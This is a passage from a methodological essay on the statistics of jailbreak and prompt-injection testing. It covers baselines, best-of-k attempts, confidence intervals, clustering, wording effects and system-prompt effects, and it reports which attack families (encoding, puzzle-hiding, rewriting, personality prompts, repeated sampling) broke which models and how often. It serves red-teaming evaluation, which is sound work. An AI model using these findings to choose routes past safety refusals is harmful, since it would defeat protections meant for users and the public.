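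They then reran the sampling experiment in which a higher temperature had spread out the success probabilities of individual requests but mostly hadn't changed their average. In the rerun, they sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. On the 13B model, where the average was about 20 percent, the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings allowed more randomness. Requests that had almost never succeeded now succeeded occasionally, and 49 attempts were often enough to produce a success. The extra randomness had made the model more like Z and less like X. The result was less clear for the smaller 7B model, because its one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

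Unequal attempts can also make an attack look better than no attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request, but gave the unmodified requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88 percent on this model, and most of the others scored below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 isn't meaningful. The 83 percent also includes requests that were never very harmful, and a temperature of 2.0 is far above normal settings.

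A later experiment by Nguyen and colleagues avoids the unusual temperature. They took 50 unmodified requests that Llama 2 7B Chat had not answered when asked once, and sent each one 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in the software they used. A language model acting as judge found at least one success for 50 percent of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42 percent. Repeating the requests therefore produced many of the successes that people expect from a jailbreak.

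In another test, on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting attack had a success rate of 64 percent and a nested-fiction attack 32 percent when the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses per request and the nested-fiction attack only one. With a limit of five responses each, the rewriting attack's rate was 16 percent and the nested-fiction attack's was 66 percent. The rewriting attack was also cut from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may explain only part of the reversal.

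Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so these percentages are very weak evidence about current models. But the problem with the comparisons is arithmetical, so it applies to any model whose responses vary.

### What to do with the baseline

A panel needs a baseline for every model because baseline rates can differ widely. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sent plain requests from a standard collection to eight model configurations, and the share of safe responses ranged from 54.8 to 100 percent. An attack that had no effect would score about 45 percent on the weakest configuration.

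The baseline should have the same settings and the same number of attempts as the attack. In the experiment with 100 repeated requests, an attack that reached 50 percent after 100 attempts would appear to add 50 percentage points to a one-shot baseline of zero. It would add nothing to a baseline that also had 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting both the one-shot and the repeated baseline, so readers can separate the effect of the altered prompt from the effect of trying again.

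Once a tester has a baseline, they can summarise the result in three common ways. The raw rate is the success rate under attack, and ignores the baseline. The difference, which Maple and colleagues call the Resilience Gap, is the raw rate minus the baseline rate. The third summary leaves out every request the model answered at baseline and gives the success rate on the rest. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) used this third method, attacking only the 93.65 percent of requests in the collection that the model had originally refused.

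These summaries can rank the same two models differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that evolves its prompts over many rounds, using 50 requests per model:

| Summary | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 24% | 0% |
| Raw rate under attack | 64% | 46% |
| Difference from baseline | 40 points | 46 points |
| Rate among requests refused at baseline | 53% to 84% | 46% |

Vicuna looks more vulnerable by the raw rate, and Qwen3 by the difference. The last row has a range for Vicuna because the published totals don't show which requests succeeded in each condition. Vicuna answered 12 of the 50 requests at baseline and 32 under attack. If those 32 included all 12 from the baseline, the attack overcame 20 of the 38 refusals, or 53 percent. If they included none of the 12, it overcame 32, or 84 percent. Either way, Vicuna is the more vulnerable model by this measure. With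 50 requests, gaps this small could be due to chance, but more requests wouldn't remove the disagreement between the summaries.

The raw rate is the right choice for someone who wants to know how much harmful material an attacker can get out of a model, since the attacker doesn't care whether the attack was necessary. But it is a poor measure of the attack itself. The difference between the raw rate and the rate for plain requests shows what the attack adds overall, but its maximum varies from model to model. If a model already answers 45 percent of plain requests, an attack can add at most 55 percentage points.

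The rate among refused requests removes this ceiling and comes closest of the three to measuring how often an attack defeats a refusal, but it has two weaknesses. Each model ends up with a different set of requests, and a permissive model may be left with only the hardest ones. Sampling can also make a useless attack look effective. If a model answers every plain request with a probability of 20 percent, it will refuse about 80 out of 100 at baseline. If the tester then applies a useless attack to those 80, about 16 will succeed simply because the model had another chance to answer. The attack would appear to overcome 20 percent of refusals, while the difference from baseline would correctly be around zero. Resending the refused requests without the attack would reveal the problem.

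Only the difference from the baseline can show that an attack backfired. Claude Opus 4.6 answered some plain requests in Barton-Cooper's test but none inside the template, so its raw rate and its rate among refused requests are both zero, while the difference is minus 8 points. The difference is probably the best single number for comparing an attack's effect across a panel of models, provided that the baseline appears beside it. Publishing each request's results with and without the attack would be better still, because readers could then calculate all three measures.

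### Matching the count to the attacker

The right number of attempts depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who hides instructions in one email to one person, whose AI agent will read it once, gets a single attempt, so the one-shot rate describes the recipient's risk. If the attacker sends the email to 10,000 people with similar agents, each recipient's risk is still the one-shot rate, but at a rate of 1 percent the attacker can expect 100 victims.

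A jailbreaker can usually try again, so the best-of-k rate is more relevant. The same is true of an injection if the attacker can keep sending new messages to the same agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of five malicious tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If all five tasks had been equally easy, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to almost 100 percent, so the average must include some tasks that the agent resisted well. CAISI advises looking at the tasks separately, since sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files are very different outcomes.

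As k grows without limit, the best-of-k rate approaches the share of requests for which p is above zero, which no finite test can measure exactly. Providers may limit the number of attempts by suspending accounts that send suspicious requests. A tester can set k to a number of attempts that a realistic attacker could make, or plot the success rate against k and let readers find the point that applies to them. Best-of-k also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success among many failures. This is easy if the goal is a working program, but could be difficult for a novice with 100 different sets of laboratory instructions. In the Llama 2 experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, using a separate scoring model instead of the judge to choose the response lowered the success rate only modestly.

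Some developers now publish results for several values of k. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that injections against Claude Opus 4.6, when it was operating a computer's graphical interface, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. Added safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When VentureBeat later compared the safety documents of four developers, only Anthropic's showed how injection success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from its own test of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. That score isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies measured different things.

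## How much results vary by chance

In the hypothetical panel, the jailbreak succeeded 14 times out of 20 on Model A and 9 times on Model B. A tester who repeated the whole test would probably get different counts, even if neither model had changed. The tester needs to know how much the counts can vary by chance before drawing conclusions from the difference between the models.

### Three sources of chance

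Results vary by chance partly because the model samples its response, so the same request can produce different responses. The tester has also picked a few harmful requests out of many possible ones, and a different selection might have been easier or harder. Finally, if the judge is a language model running at a temperature above zero, it may label the same response differently a second time.

Suppose a tester uses N requests, collects K responses to each, and gets J verdicts on each response. The variance of the measured success rate is then

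variance = [ V_requests + (V_responses + V_verdicts / J) / K ] / N

where V_requests is the variance in success probability between requests, V_responses is the variance between responses to the same request, and V_verdicts is the variance between verdicts on the same response. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula without the verdict term, which a sampling judge makes necessary. More verdicts reduce only the last term, more responses reduce the last two, and more requests reduce everything.

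Model Y from the previous section answers half of all requests with a probability of 40 percent and never answers the rest, so its true rate is 20 percent. With 20 requests and one response to each, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points. Ten responses per request would reduce it to 5.1 points, but even an unlimited number would only reduce it to 4.5, because the result would still depend on which requests were chosen by chance.

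Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a tester who cares only about a specific set of questions can ignore the element of chance in which questions were selected. This is often the case in regression testing, which checks for known failures.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four small open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At a temperature of 1, between 13 and 24 percent of the requests got more than one label, depending on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, many of the unstable requests were borderline ones about copyrighted text. An overall success rate varies less than individual results do, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

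Larsen could also isolate the judge's contribution to this variation, because some of the five responses to a request were identical. The judge labeled identical responses inconsistently for 9 of 154 requests to Qwen 2.5, but for only 1 of 643 requests to Llama. A tester who measures a judge's consistency on one model therefore can't assume it will be the same on the rest of the panel.

### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

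*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that regression suites rely on responses being repeatable at temperature zero, although they can still vary.

Rounding can make a model respond differently to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines (2025), gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions behind each token's score. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and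 the rest of the response may then differ.

Thinking Machines sent one harmless prompt to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the changed software took 42 seconds instead of 26. Testers can make this change when they run an open-weight model on their own machines, but usually not when a company hosts the model. The effect of batch size is also not easy to predict. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt's output changed in a batch of 8 but not in a batch of 32 or 128.

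Models also differ in how repeatable their outputs are. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two hosted models ten times each at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

But different wording usually leads to the same verdict. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts through three small models under different batch conditions at temperature zero. Automated scoring suggested that the batch had changed 0.51 percent of the safety results, but a manual review of 63 candidates confirmed only 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16 percent. Larsen found a much higher rate at temperature zero, with 5 to 12 percent of requests getting mixed labels. However, Larsen compared five runs and counted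 any change among three labels, and some of the changes came from the judge.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes what the test measures. Model Z answers each request 20 percent of the time at its normal temperature. At temperature zero it might refuse them all, since refusing is more likely each time. The tester would then get a score of zero on every run, even though an attacker could break the model in a few tries at its normal temperature.

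### A margin of error for 20 trials

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If testers calculated 95 percent intervals for many separate tests, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The most familiar formula is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly in small tests. For 2 successes in 20 trials it gives a range from −3 to 23 percent, and for no successes it gives a range of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such error bars are usually much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

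The Wilson interval is a better choice. It contains every true rate that would put the measured rate within 1.96 standard errors, and its limits are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the measured rate, n the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 2 successes in 20 trials, p̂ is 0.1 and z²/n is 0.192. The centre of the interval is (0.1 + 0.096) / 1.192, or 16.4 percent, and the margin on each side is 13.7 points. The interval therefore runs from about 3 to 30 percent. The same calculation for 7 successes gives about 18 to 57 percent.

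These two intervals overlap, so a true rate of 25 percent on both models would be compatible with both results. But two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is too large to be plausible as chance, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two models had the same true rate, a standard test (Fisher's exact test) gives a probability of about 13 percent for a gap at least as large as 7 against 2, which is weak evidence of a difference. The intervals for models A and B also overlap, at 48 to 85 percent for A's 14 successes and 26 to 66 percent for B's 9, so the newer version may be no safer than the old one.

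### What zero successes prove

Model D had no successes in 20 trials. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this, we can ask which rate would produce a run of n failures only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For Model D the upper bound is 14 percent. In Barton-Cooper's test, three newer Claude models had no successes on 179 requests, and the upper bound for 179 independent trials is about 1.7 percent. This bound is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the top of a two-sided interval. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would still have no successes in 179 trials about one time in six.

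Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a tester is choosing between two hypotheses, that the success rate is p or that it is half of p. After n trials without a success, the odds in favour of the lower rate go up by a factor of

[ (1 − p/2) / (1 − p) ]^n

The factor depends heavily on how rare the failures are. These are the values for Barton-Cooper's 179 requests and for the 520 in AdvBench, a widely used collection:

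| Trials without a success | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 | 2.5 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 520 | 13.7 | 1.30 | 1.03 |

A factor of 1 means that the tester has learned nothing from the result. Kaur's main conclusion is that a clean result on a test of ordinary size is good evidence about common failures and almost no evidence about rare ones. When the comparison is between a failure rate of p and a rate of half p, changing the odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials if p is 1 percent and 46,049 if it is 0.01 percent. If p is below about 0.0014 percent, even 100,000 clean trials can't change the odds twofold. Other pairs of hypotheses give different figures, but any pair becomes harder to tell apart as both rates approach zero.

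Kaur also argues, correctly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 trials, this happens when p is above 0.13 percent. The comparison can mislead, however, because a model with a p of 1 percent would fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure is also evidence for a lower rate.

A run of failures also means little if the attack rarely works on any model. Kaur recommends including a positive control, a model already known to have the problem, to show that the procedure can detect it. In a replay, the tester can use the model on which they found the jailbreak.

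### Ten responses to the same request

The two models in the 20-trial example would be easy to tell apart with 200 trials each at the same success rates. With 20 and 70 successes out of 200, the intervals are 7 to 15 percent and 29 to 42 percent. But the trials have to be independent, and ten responses to each of 20 requests are not. If the first few responses to a request are all refusals, the rest probably will be too.

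Kaur gives the standard correction:

effective number of trials = n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

where m is the number of responses per request and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same request. If ρ is 0, all 200 trials count in full. If it is 1, the other nine responses to each request add nothing, and the tester really has 20 trials. Models X, Y and Z all have a true success rate of 20 percent, but their requests vary in different ways:

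| Model | Success probabilities | ρ | Effective trials out of 200 | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% on a fifth of requests, 0% on the rest | 1 | 20 | ±18 points |
| Y | 40% on half of requests, 0% on the rest | 0.25 | 62 | ±10 points |
| Z | 20% on every request | 0 | 200 | ±6 points |

A tester who treated the 200 responses as independent would report ±6 points for all three.

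A tester can calculate the standard error clustered by request without estimating ρ. They calculate the success rate for each of the 20 requests, then divide the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of 20. With so few requests, multiplying the standard error by about 2.1 gives a better 95 percent margin than multiplying by 1.96. Another option is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws 20 requests at random from the original 20, allowing repeats and keeping all ten responses to each request together. It recalculates the overall success rate for each draw, and the spread of those rates shows the uncertainty.

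Requests can form clusters too. If a tester wrote 100 requests by rewording ten basic ones, the 100 requests form ten clusters, one for each basic request. Miller found that clustering made the standard error three times larger on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage. In an adaptive search, the whole campaign is one cluster. Kaur counts a hundred prompts by one expert, each based on the last response, as one trial.

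Published results don't always include enough detail to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

### Comparing models request by request

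Every model on a panel usually gets the same requests, which makes comparisons more precise. If the test happens to contain many easy requests, all the models' success rates will rise together, and the differences between them will change less.

McNemar's test uses this when there is one response per request. Suppose an attack succeeds on 35 of 100 requests with one model and 25 with another, and that the results match up like this:

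| | Second model answers | Second model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First model answers | 24 | 11 |
| First model refuses | 1 | 64 |

The 88 requests on which the models agree can't show which one is more vulnerable, so the test ignores them. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of the 12 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would then be 0.6 percent. A test that used only the totals, 35 and 25, would give a probability of about 12 percent and fail to detect the difference.

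The gain depends on the same requests being easy for both models. If they had shared only 9 successes, the disagreements would have been 26 and 16, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 16 percent.

If each model answers each request several times, the tester can calculate the difference between the two models' success rates on each request and use a paired bootstrap. The tester repeatedly draws whole requests as before, keeping both models' results together, and recalculates the average difference each time. If the middle 95 percent of these averages excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired and clustered comparisons.

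Wang compared thousands of pairs of models to measure how much these methods help. On a test of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison could detect the difference. Pairing and averaging over repeated responses reduced that gap to between 2 and 4 points. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, mainly in coding and mathematics, so the gain could be smaller for jailbreaks.

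### How many differences are false

Comparing every pair of seven models takes 21 tests. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. Even if all seven models were equally vulnerable, the 21 tests would produce about one false difference on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 66 percent. The real chance is somewhat lower because the pairs share models. False differences also tend to come in groups, because a model with an unlucky result appears in six of the 21 comparisons.

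Niloy and Rahaman (2026) ran a panel of this size in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. They sent 250 prompts, 50 for each of five types of attack, to each of seven open-weight models and collected one response per prompt. A language model judged that Mistral 7B gave at least partly harmful responses to 62.0 percent of the prompts. The rates for the other six models ranged from 17.2 percent for Llama 3 8B to 30.8 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. The differences were statistically significant for 14 of the 21 pairs of models, but the researchers state that they did not correct for the number of comparisons.

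The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.24 percent for 21. Applied to the published rates, it leaves nine of the 14 differences significant. Holm's method starts with the same threshold and relaxes it after each comparison that passes, and it also leaves nine. Six of the nine involve Mistral 7B. Among the other six models, only three of 15 pairs still differ significantly. The study therefore gives strong evidence that Mistral 7B is more vulnerable than the rest, but little evidence about how the others rank.

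The five differences that drop out may be real. Niloy and Rahaman gave every model the same prompts but compared the models with an unpaired test, and a paired test might have recovered some of them. The averages also depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Llama 3 8B had a rate of 64 percent on disguised text, such as requests in code or cipher, and between 0 and 18 percent on the other four types. For generalizing to types of attack that weren't tested, the sample size is five, however many prompts each type has.

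A result that passes a strict significance test can still come from systematic error. A cruder judge, which looked for refusal phrases, scored Llama 3 8B at 16.8 percent and Llama 3.1 8B at 40.8 percent. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the main judge scored the two models at 17.2 and 18.4 percent. The cruder judge had missed many refusals because they contained curly apostrophes.

### Ten verdicts on one response

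Monteuuis and colleagues studied how chance affects the judge's verdict. They tested four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text. They compared the usual rule, which counts one harmful verdict as a success, with a rule that required ten harmful verdicts in a row. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, the stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. One attack's success rate fell from 96 to 80 percent.

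These drops disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so they came from the judge giving different verdicts on the same response. The paper presents them as evidence that jailbreaks are less reliable than their published success rates suggest, but they are weak evidence of how often a jailbreak prompt would work if someone sent it again.

The claim that a single verdict inflates success rates also depends on what should count as a success. If a judge labels a borderline response harmful 90 percent of the time, the response will get ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35 percent of the time, so a rule requiring unanimity would usually record it as a failure. A single verdict is noisy, but over many responses it gives the right average for that judge. A majority vote would reduce the noise and be much less strict than unanimity.

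The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of the judge's temperature. According to the introduction, raising it from 0 to 1 inflates the success rate from a single verdict by up to 54 points. According to the results section, the same change lowers success rates by 15 to 54 points, with the largest drop, from 86 to 32 percent, occurring with ten verdicts. The second version is more plausible, since a more random judge is less likely to give the same verdict ten times. But it applies to the ten-verdict rule, so it can't support the introduction's claim about single verdicts.

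The number of requests is unclear too. The results section describes ten, while an appendix gives 1,000. Ten seems more likely, because most of the reported rates are multiples of 2 percent, which fits the 50 results that ten requests with five runs each would produce. A drop of 24 points would then be 12 results, which could come from as few as three requests. The study shows that a sampling judge can change a success rate substantially, but it is too small to reliably estimate the change on other panels.

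### Choosing the numbers of requests and repeats

Miller gives a formula for the number of requests needed to compare two models in a paired test:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, K is the number of responses per request, and ω² is the variance across requests of the difference between the models' true success rates. The two models' average variances between responses to the same request are σ_A² and σ_B². For a 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

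A tester can choose the numbers as follows:

1. Decide which difference would matter, for example 10 percentage points, and how many pairs of models to compare. Comparing each model only with the source model takes six tests on a panel of seven, instead of 21.
2. Run a pilot on two models with about 30 requests and five responses to each, using the temperature and judge planned for the full test. Estimate ω² and the two values of σ² from the results.
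3. Put the estimates into the formula with several values of K. If ω² were 0.06 and both values of σ² were 0.10, these would be the numbers of requests needed to detect a difference of 10 points:

| Responses per request | One comparison | 21 comparisons with Bonferroni's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 392 |
| 5 | 79 | 151 |
| 10 | 63 | 121 |

4. Add requests before adding repeats, if good requests are available. In this example, 205 requests with one response each are as informative as 79 requests with five responses each, which would take 395 responses per model. Repeats are worth the cost when requests are scarce, or when the tester wants a best-of-k rate. New responses are also a better use of money than extra verdicts on old ones if they cost about the same, because they average out both kinds of luck.
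5. Plan differently for models that almost never fail. According to Kaur, an unpaired test needs about 4,670 requests per model to detect a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It is usually more realistic to aim for an upper bound. About 300 independent requests without a success put the rate below 1 percent, and about 3,000 put it below 0.1 percent.
6. Fix the numbers before the full test begins. A tester who keeps adding requests until a difference becomes significant will find false ones far more than 5 percent of the time.

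## How wording and settings change the result

Suppose a tester writes one role-play template, combines it with each of 400 harmful requests, and sends the resulting prompts to every model on a panel. The margin of error for each model's success rate will be small, but it applies only to that template. Another tester with the same idea would have worded the template differently and might have found a very different success rate.

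### One wording is a sample of one

A claim that role-play works on a model is about role-play prompts in general, so testing a single template samples only one of the reasonable ways to write such a prompt. If the finding is about the template itself, there is no need to sample other wordings.

The variance formula for a success rate then needs another term. With W wordings, N requests and K responses to each combination of the two, and leaving out the judge, it becomes

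variance = V_wordings / W + V_requests / N + (V_pairings + V_responses / K) / (W × N)

where V_wordings is the variance in success rate between wordings, and V_pairings is the extra variance that arises because some wordings suit some requests better than others. Extra requests or responses do nothing to the first term, which depends only on the number of wordings.

For example, suppose that the success rates of different wordings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so V_wordings is 0.01. If the other variances are 0.06 for requests, 0.03 for pairings and 0.12 for responses, a tester who can afford 400 responses per model gets these standard errors:

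| Design | Standard error if the tester ignores wording | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 50 requests, 8 responses each | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| 1 wording, 400 requests, 1 response each | 2.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 8 wordings, 50 requests, 1 response each | 4.0 points | 5.3 points |

The second design looks the most precise, but its true error is almost twice that of the third.

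Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, derives a more general formula for tests that use AI judges. In simulations, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because they narrowed without moving closer to it. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes a similar point with simulated scores from AI models grading language learners. Repeating one prompt on one model five times raised a measure of reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while using four scores, from two prompts on each of two models, raised it to 0.88.

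Wording doesn't always matter this much. When Messing gave models a multiple-choice exam with four versions of the instructions, accuracy varied only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. But those were ordinary instructions, while a jailbreak depends on its wording to avoid a refusal, so its success rate will probably vary more.

### When a wording suits one model better than another

A wording has a main effect if it works better or worse across the whole panel. Wording and model interact if the effect of changing the wording depends on the model. In this hypothetical example, a tester tries two wordings of one technique on two models:

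| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Model Q | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 35% | |

The main effect of wording is 15 points, the difference between the two averages in the bottom row. The interaction is the change in the gap between the models. P is more vulnerable by 20 points with Wording 1, and Q is more vulnerable by 10 with Wording 2, so the gap changes by 30 points and the ranking reverses. A tester who used only Wording 1 could collect thousands of responses and become increasingly confident that P is the more vulnerable model.

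A ranking of models from a single template is unreliable because wording and model interact, so the same template can lower one model's rate more than another's. If wording had only a main effect, a weak template would lower every model's rate by the same amount, and one template would be enough to compare them.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind. The researchers translated 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages. In the original English, Llama 3.3 70B answered 13 percent of the requests and Olmo 3.1 32B answered none. After translation, Llama answered an average of 5.3 percent and Olmo 13.7 percent. The researchers also replaced some harmful terms, so translation may not explain the whole change.

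The effect of wording can vary widely between models even when its average effect is close to zero. In Messing's analysis of AI judges rating the safety of responses, the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance by itself, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4 percent. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak template depended on different components on different models, which suggests that jailbreaks behave similarly.

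### Best, average and any variant

Papers on jailbreaks often report only the variant of an attack that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that this leaves out how typical the best variant is, and how many requests other variants would break. They propose two measures:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best success rate − average success rate) / best success rate

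Union Coverage = share of requests that at least one variant breaks

The first is 0 if all variants work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works.

The researchers tested an attack in which one language model writes a prompt and revises it after seeing the target's response. They used 100 harmful requests and nine variants of the attack, which combined three instruction templates for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds.

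| | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Best variant | 69% | 75% |
| Average of nine variants | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| Variant Sensitivity Measure | 0.425 | 0.312 |
| Union Coverage | 88% | 93% |

On both models, the best variant used three rounds and a template that appeals to authority. Most of its lead over the average comes from the number of rounds, and the template made much less difference than the headline figures imply. Among the three-round variants alone, the average rises to 59 percent on Mistral and 66.7 percent on Qwen, and the sensitivity measure falls to about 0.14 and 0.11, respectively.

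The union figures also reflect repetition, because trying three templates means attacking each request three times, which alone raises the success rate. With three rounds, the templates had success rates of 53, 55 and 69 percent on Mistral. If success with one template were unrelated to success with another, the three together would break about 93 percent of the requests, slightly more than the 88 percent observed. Running the best template three times might have done as well, but the researchers did not test this. Their data show that an attacker with several templates can break many more requests than the best single attempt, but not that the templates have different strengths.

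The same paper reports even larger gaps for an attack that teaches the model a code and then makes the request in it. Among 36 variants on Mistral, the best had a success rate of 81 percent, the average was 15.9 percent, and each request succeeded with at least one variant. But most variants hardly worked, and adding weak variants to a test always raises the sensitivity measure. The best variant also left all 26 letters unchanged, by the paper's own definition, so its requests were not in code. Without a baseline of plain requests, we can't tell how much of the 81 percent came from the attack.

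### Thirty attacks on ten models

Published success rates for different attacks usually come from tests with different models, requests and judges. *Jailbreak Foundry* addresses this by rebuilding 30 attacks from their papers and running them all in one harness. One AI agent turns each paper into a plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan.

Under settings close to those of the original papers, the new success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Larger errors in both directions largely cancel out in this average. They ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high, and were typically 5.7 points. The procedure is also biased towards high results, because the agents made an extra round of repairs when an attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, but not when it overshot.

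Two testers could run what they believe is the same attack and get very different results, because small implementation details matter a lot for some attacks. For five attacks, the researchers compared versions built from the paper alone with versions that also used the original code. Using the code raised the average success rate from 66.5 to 86.3 percent, and one attack gained 48.6 percentage points. According to the researchers, the code mostly supplied details that the papers had left out, such as default settings, prompt formatting and rules for retrying.

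The main experiment ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5 percent of the time on average, but individual attacks ranged from 0 to 94 percent, and six never worked. GPT-OSS-120B looked much safer, with an average of 9.1 percent and no successes for half the attacks. But one attack that hid the request in a puzzle succeeded 82 percent of the time. A panel that used only that attack would have made GPT-OSS-120B look highly vulnerable.

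Some of these differences depend on how an attack presents the request. Attacks that rewrote it as code, a database query or a similar formal structure averaged 65.2 percent on GPT-5.1 and 2.1 percent on GPT-OSS-120B. The gap is very large, but the *Jailbreak Foundry* conference slides from ICML 2026 list only three attacks of this type, so they are good evidence about those three and weaker evidence about formal structures in general.

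The researchers also report that the best search method depends on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that learned from the model's responses averaged 71.5 percent success, and attacks that tried many independent variants averaged 45.0 percent. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, with averages of 26.8 and 50.9 percent. However, only five attacks used independent variants, and two of those were versions of a single attack, so they form a cluster, as requests can. Those two succeeded 94 and 90 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged 23.5 percent, so the reversal disappears when the two are excluded.

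### Ordinary system prompts

The effect of a setting, like that of wording, can depend on the model. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack fixed and changed only the target's system prompt. They tested three attacks on seven open-weight models, using 50 requests and a temperature of zero. They compared the default system prompt with five that each gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or anxious, and did not mention safety.

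In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality had a higher success rate than the default. This is weak evidence that the default setting makes models look unusually safe, because the comparison sets one default against the worst of five alternatives. If the default were no safer or riskier than the others, at least one of the five would have a higher rate about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of 21 combinations. In 11 of the 18 cases, the increase was 8 points or less, which is at most four requests. In 12 combinations, at least one personality was also safer than the default.

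A few of the individual changes are far too large to dismiss. One attack, which used the model's token probabilities to choose text to add to the request, had these success rates:

| | Default | Conscientious personality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 14% |

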